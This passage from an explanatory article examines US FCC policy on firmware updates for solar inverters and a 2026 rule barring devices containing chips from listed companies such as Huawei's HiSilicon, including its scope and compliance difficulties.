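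A legal ban on updates would also be a poor defence against a malicious supplier. It would stop an honest maker from sending patches, but a maker planning sabotage, or a hacker with access to the maker's servers, could ignore it. The inverter would still be connected and would still accept a file with the right signature. To close the channel, the owner has to disconnect the inverter or block its traffic.

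Large operators such as utilities and data centres can avoid much of the dilemma by keeping inverters off the internet and having their own staff test and install each patch. An undocumented radio would defeat the first precaution, which is one reason the Reuters report caused alarm. A household cannot test firmware, so it must choose between trusting the maker and going without patches. The FCC's waivers apply to both kinds of owner and do not require testing or local control.

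The waiver for inverters lasts about 29 months, which is much shorter than an inverter's life. If a unit installed in July 2026 runs for ten years, the waiver covers only

29 / 120 ≈ 24%

of that time. Companies can also keep selling previously authorised models, so some inverters will be nearly new when it expires. The FCC will probably extend it, because the reasons for patching them will not have changed. But an owner buying today cannot be sure of lawful updates after 2028, whatever the maker promises. Here the US government would be withholding updates from its own country's users. It nearly did so in 2019, when it listed Huawei and then issued a temporary licence to keep rural American phone networks supplied with fixes.

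### The first products blocked for their chips

The component rule the FCC adopted in July covers almost any part with digital electronics, which the FCC calls a logic-bearing component. A plain battery cell does not count, but the FCC expects that a battery management system would. It also treats a BMC as logic-bearing.

The rule took effect on 13 October 2026. Nine days later the FCC used it for the first time, to bar a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera from the US market. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that both contained chips from HiSilicon, the Huawei subsidiary that designs the Ascend accelerators. The FCC noted that HiSilicon markets its products as designed for surveillance, with built-in detection of human faces, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, called the devices potential spyware. The report mentions no evidence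 that either device had spied on anyone, and Huawei did not immediately reply to a request for comment. The FCC doesn't need such evidence under the rule, which lets it bar a device based on who made the chip and what type of product it is.

The rule is much narrower than a ban on Chinese chips:

- **It covers only companies that the list names, with their subsidiaries and affiliates.** CATL and BYD, two large Chinese battery makers, are not on the list, so their battery management systems do not trigger it. Nor does a company become a named one by making drones or inverters abroad.
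- **The type of product matters.** Huawei's entry covers telecommunications equipment, so a HiSilicon chip in some other kind of machine might be allowed.
- **It applies to new authorisations.** Companies can still import, sell and use products that the FCC authorised earlier. The FCC also exempted applications that were pending when the rule took effect.
- **It covers hardware only.** A Taiwanese chip with firmware written by a listed company would not break it.

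Manufacturers may still find it difficult to comply. Wiley points out that no central list covers all the companies whose parts trigger the rule, so a manufacturer has to work out for itself whether a small supplier belongs to Huawei.

Some data-centre equipment never needs FCC authorisation. Transformers and battery cells have no digital electronics to authorise, although a monitoring unit attached to them may. Long-standing exemptions cover digital controls that a utility uses only in its own buildings, or that an owner uses only in an industrial plant. Many parts sold to go inside a server do not need separate authorisation. The finished server needs authorisation, but its supplier can normally test it and declare that it complies, without registering it with the FCC.

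*FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026), also from Wiley, summarises wider FCC proposals to refuse any device that contains any component, software or firmware from a listed company. Suppliers would have to register the products they now approve themselves, and applicants for certification would have to submit complete lists of hardware and software parts. Officials could use those lists to find some of the Chinese firmware in data centres, but the lists would not remove it.
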